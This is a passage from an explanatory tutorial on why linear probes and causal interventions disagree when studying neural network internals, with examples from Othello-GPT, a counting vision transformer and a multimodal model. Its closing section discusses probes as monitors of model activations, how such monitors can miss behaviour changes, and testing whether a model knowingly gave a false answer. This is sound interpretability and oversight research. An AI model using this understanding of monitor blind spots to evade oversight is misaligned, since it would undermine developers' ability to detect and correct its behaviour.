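As the penalty in ridge regression grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances with the label, which for a two-way label give the direction between the two class averages. A difference-of-means probe is therefore a useful second check on the agreement circuit. If its direction is very different from the logistic probe's, the researcher should test both by intervention.

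Some mismatches remain however much data the researcher collects. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, show that a decoder of brain activity can depend on a signal that the stimulus does not affect. The same can happen in a network. Suppose two activations are

x(1) = s + u and x(2) = u

where s is the subject's number and u is unrelated variation. The best predictor of s is x(1) − x(2), so the probe gives x(2) a weight of −1 even though x(2) contains nothing about the subject. Changing the subject changes only x(1). A swap along the probe's direction would instead move x(1) by half the right amount and push x(2) the same distance the wrong way. The difference of class means avoids this as long as u has the same average for singular and plural subjects.

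Weichwald and colleagues also give an example of the reverse, in which the stimulus affects one signal, which in turn affects a second. The decoder can give the second signal no weight because it adds no information about the stimulus beyond what the first provides. A low weight in a probe is therefore not evidence that a component lacks information about the property.

### Sites that matter but are hard to decode

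*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* found both kinds of disagreement in a single network, a 12-layer vision transformer trained to count between one and ten black shapes. The network has one token for each image patch, plus a CLS token from which it produces its answer.

In one experiment, the first image contained a square and a rectangle, and the second contained only the square. If the square's activation represents only the square, copying it from the first run into the second should not change the answer. But in the middle layers, copying it changed the answer from 1 to 2. The square's token must have contained information about the rest of the first image, yet linear probes on such tokens predicted the count poorly in those layers.

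| Token | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Count hard to decode, but patching changes the answer | Count over 90% decodable, but patching has no effect |
| CLS | Count over 90% decodable, but patching has no effect | Patching changes the answer |

The paper's tentative explanation is that in the middle layers, the CLS token is still collecting information from the shape tokens. Patching a shape token changes what the CLS token collects, while a value patched into the CLS token itself may not last, because later layers keep adding to it. By the final layers, the shape tokens have no further influence.

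The architecture explains part of this. After the last attention layer, no information at a shape token can reach the answer. Similarly, in GPT-2, changing the residual stream at "keys" after the last layer can't affect the verb the model predicts at the end of the prompt. Before describing such information as unused, a researcher should check that the site still has a route to the output.

The probe's task was harder than the intervention's, which may help explain why their results differed for the shape tokens in the middle layers. The probe had to choose among ten counts from one randomly selected shape token, whereas the patching experiment measured only whether the network favoured 2 over 1. Patching also transferred the count imperfectly. When the first image contained three shapes and the second only one of them, patching that shape's token raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to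 3. This suggests that each token carries partial information about the count, which would also explain the probes' poor performance. A fairer comparison would train a probe to distinguish images with one shape from images with two.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, report what seems to be a more extreme case. They found the direction between the average activations for text and for images in Qwen3-VL-8B, which handles both, and removed it while the model worked on text-only problems. In one test, accuracy on questions about coloured objects fell from 81.3% to 52.7%, while a control task was unaffected. Removing any of 100 random directions had no comparable effect. Yet a probe that used only the text-image direction was just 54.0% accurate.

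That probe, however, only predicted whether a prompt came from a navigation task or a logic task. The two tasks use such different words that probes on random directions averaged 82.5%. Removing the direction also hardly affected the navigation task in this model. The 54.0% therefore shows only that the direction is a poor way to tell those two tasks apart, not that the model uses information that a probe can't find.

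Zhang and colleagues also ran a better-matched test using only navigation problems. Probes on Qwen3-VL-8B's full activation vectors predicted whether a path ended ahead of or behind its starting point with 84.2% accuracy, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common answer. Across the models they tested, the directions that mattered in interventions were mostly weak predictors of such details, which were easier to decode from other directions.

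In another of their models, Emu3, a probe predicted the endpoint with 90.4% accuracy, although the model answered only 12% to 18% of the same navigation problems correctly. They conclude that Emu3 has the information and fails to use it. But the probe did best at the embedding layer, so it may have computed the endpoint itself from the wording of the instructions.

### When the labels don't match the network's variable

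A probe can also fail because the researcher has labelled the wrong version of a property. This happened with Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes did poorly at predicting whether each square held a black or a white disc, while nonlinear probes did well. Linear probes succeeded once researchers relabelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

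The change of labels matters because the colour of a disc depends on two things at once. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. If the network stores ownership, it stores

m = c × t

which is +1 when the disc belongs to the player about to move. On Black's turns m equals c, and on White's turns it equals −c, so over the whole game the two are uncorrelated if the combinations are equally common. Giving a linear probe t as well doesn't help, because recovering c requires multiplying m by t. A multilayer probe can do that multiplication.

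When a multilayer probe succeeds where a linear one fails, it may only be converting the variable the network represents into the one the researcher labelled, so the usual advice to distrust it may not apply. Finding other labels on which a linear probe works is good evidence for this explanation, especially if changing the activations along that probe's direction has the predicted effect.

The same thing could happen with subject-verb agreement. A circuit might encode whether the subject and the distractor match in number, while another part of the network stores the distractor's own number. A linear probe for "plural subject" would fail on the circuit's output, even though swapping that output could change the verb. Training the probe on the labels "match" and "mismatch" instead would reveal what the circuit encodes.

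### Finding the cause

The two tests first need to concern the same property, on the same prompts, at the same layer and token position. If they do, the researcher can look for a specific cause. When a property is decodable but the intervention has little effect, these are the main candidates:

| Likely explanation | Example | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The probe worked the property out itself | b² in the network trained on a² + b | Repeat the probe on control labels and on an untrained network |
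| The probe's direction is wrong | Birth year without a penalty | Swap the circuit's whole output, then refit the probe with a penalty |
| Later components no longer use the site | Shape tokens in the final layers | Repeat the intervention at earlier layers |
| Another component supplies the same information | Backup heads in the IOI circuit | Intervene on both components together |
| The behaviour doesn't require the property | The next token after a toxic sentence | Score a behaviour that does |

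Swapping the circuit's whole output is usually the best place to start, because it doesn't depend on the probe's direction. Suppose this full swap changes the verb on 71% of the prompts where it should, while swapping only along the probe's direction changes it on 6%. Then the network is using the agreement circuit, and the problem is the probe's direction. If the full swap also changes the verb on only 6% of those prompts, a better probe won't help.

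In that case, the researcher can swap the entire residual stream at the last token, just after the circuit's layer. If the verb now changes, later layers are getting the subject's number from that position, and some of that information must come from outside the circuit. Swapping the circuit together with other components likely to carry the number should identify the source. If the verb still doesn't change, later attention heads may be reading the number from the token "keys". Repeating the swap after each later layer will show at which layer the last token begins to determine the verb.

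Looking at the weights that connect a site to later components can also help. If no later component can respond to a direction, that direction is unlikely to influence the output, however well a probe decodes it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes preliminary work on using a feature's downstream connections to predict whether the feature will steer the model's behaviour.

When the intervention works but the probe does not, the candidates are different:

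| Likely explanation | Example | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The labels don't match the network's variable | Black and white discs in Othello-GPT | Relabel the data in terms of what later layers need |
| Each site carries only part of the information | Shape tokens in the middle layers | Probe several tokens or heads together |
| The intervention caused general damage | A large ablation | Compare it with random changes of the same size, and swap in values from real prompts |
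| The intervention used a dormant pathway | A direction found by DAS inside an MLP | Swap the component's whole output |

An interchange intervention helps to separate the first two explanations, which are about the probe, from the last two, which are about the intervention. If the answer follows the source prompt both from singular to plural and from plural to singular, the circuit must carry something that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, and the researcher has reason to keep looking for better labels. If the answer only becomes less reliable, the probe's negative result may be correct and the intervention misleading.

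### Monitoring and assigning responsibility

How much a disagreement matters depends on the purpose of the probe. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes two needs at Anthropic that call for different kinds of evidence. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, reading their outputs may catch fewer problems, so monitoring their internal activations becomes more urgent. The company also investigates unwanted behaviour after it happens, which often requires finding out what drove the model's decision.

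A monitor only has to predict, so a probe that detects toxic text can be useful even if removing the features behind it changes none of the model's words. Its usefulness depends on how often it is right on the inputs it will actually see. Palit and colleagues' toxicity probe was 90.0% accurate on test data with equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts. Suppose it is equally accurate on both kinds, and only 100 of 10,000 messages are toxic. It would flag 90 of the toxic messages and 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct.

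Whether the model uses the information still matters for monitoring, because the probe's score and the model's behaviour can change separately. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, removing the 16 shared features flipped 12.1% of answers but changed the truth probe's score by only 5%. A monitor that flags large changes in that score could miss many of the changed answers. Further training could also alter or remove unused information without affecting the model's performance, so developers should retest a monitor after each model update.

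Showing that a circuit is responsible for a behaviour requires an intervention. Suppose a model calls a true statement false while a truth probe gives the statement a high score. The score shows that the activations distinguish this statement from false ones, but not that the model recognised the truth and chose to deceive. To test whether that information affects the answer, an investigator would have to run the same prompt again, replace the value the probe reads with one from a matched false statement, and see whether the answer changes.

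An average effect over many prompts doesn't show whether a direction caused a particular answer, so an investigator has to test that answer individually. Removing the entire truth direction in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct flipped 18.1% of answers, which shows that the direction influences the model. The other 81.9% stayed the same, either because the direction didn't determine those answers or because other parts of the model compensated for its removal.
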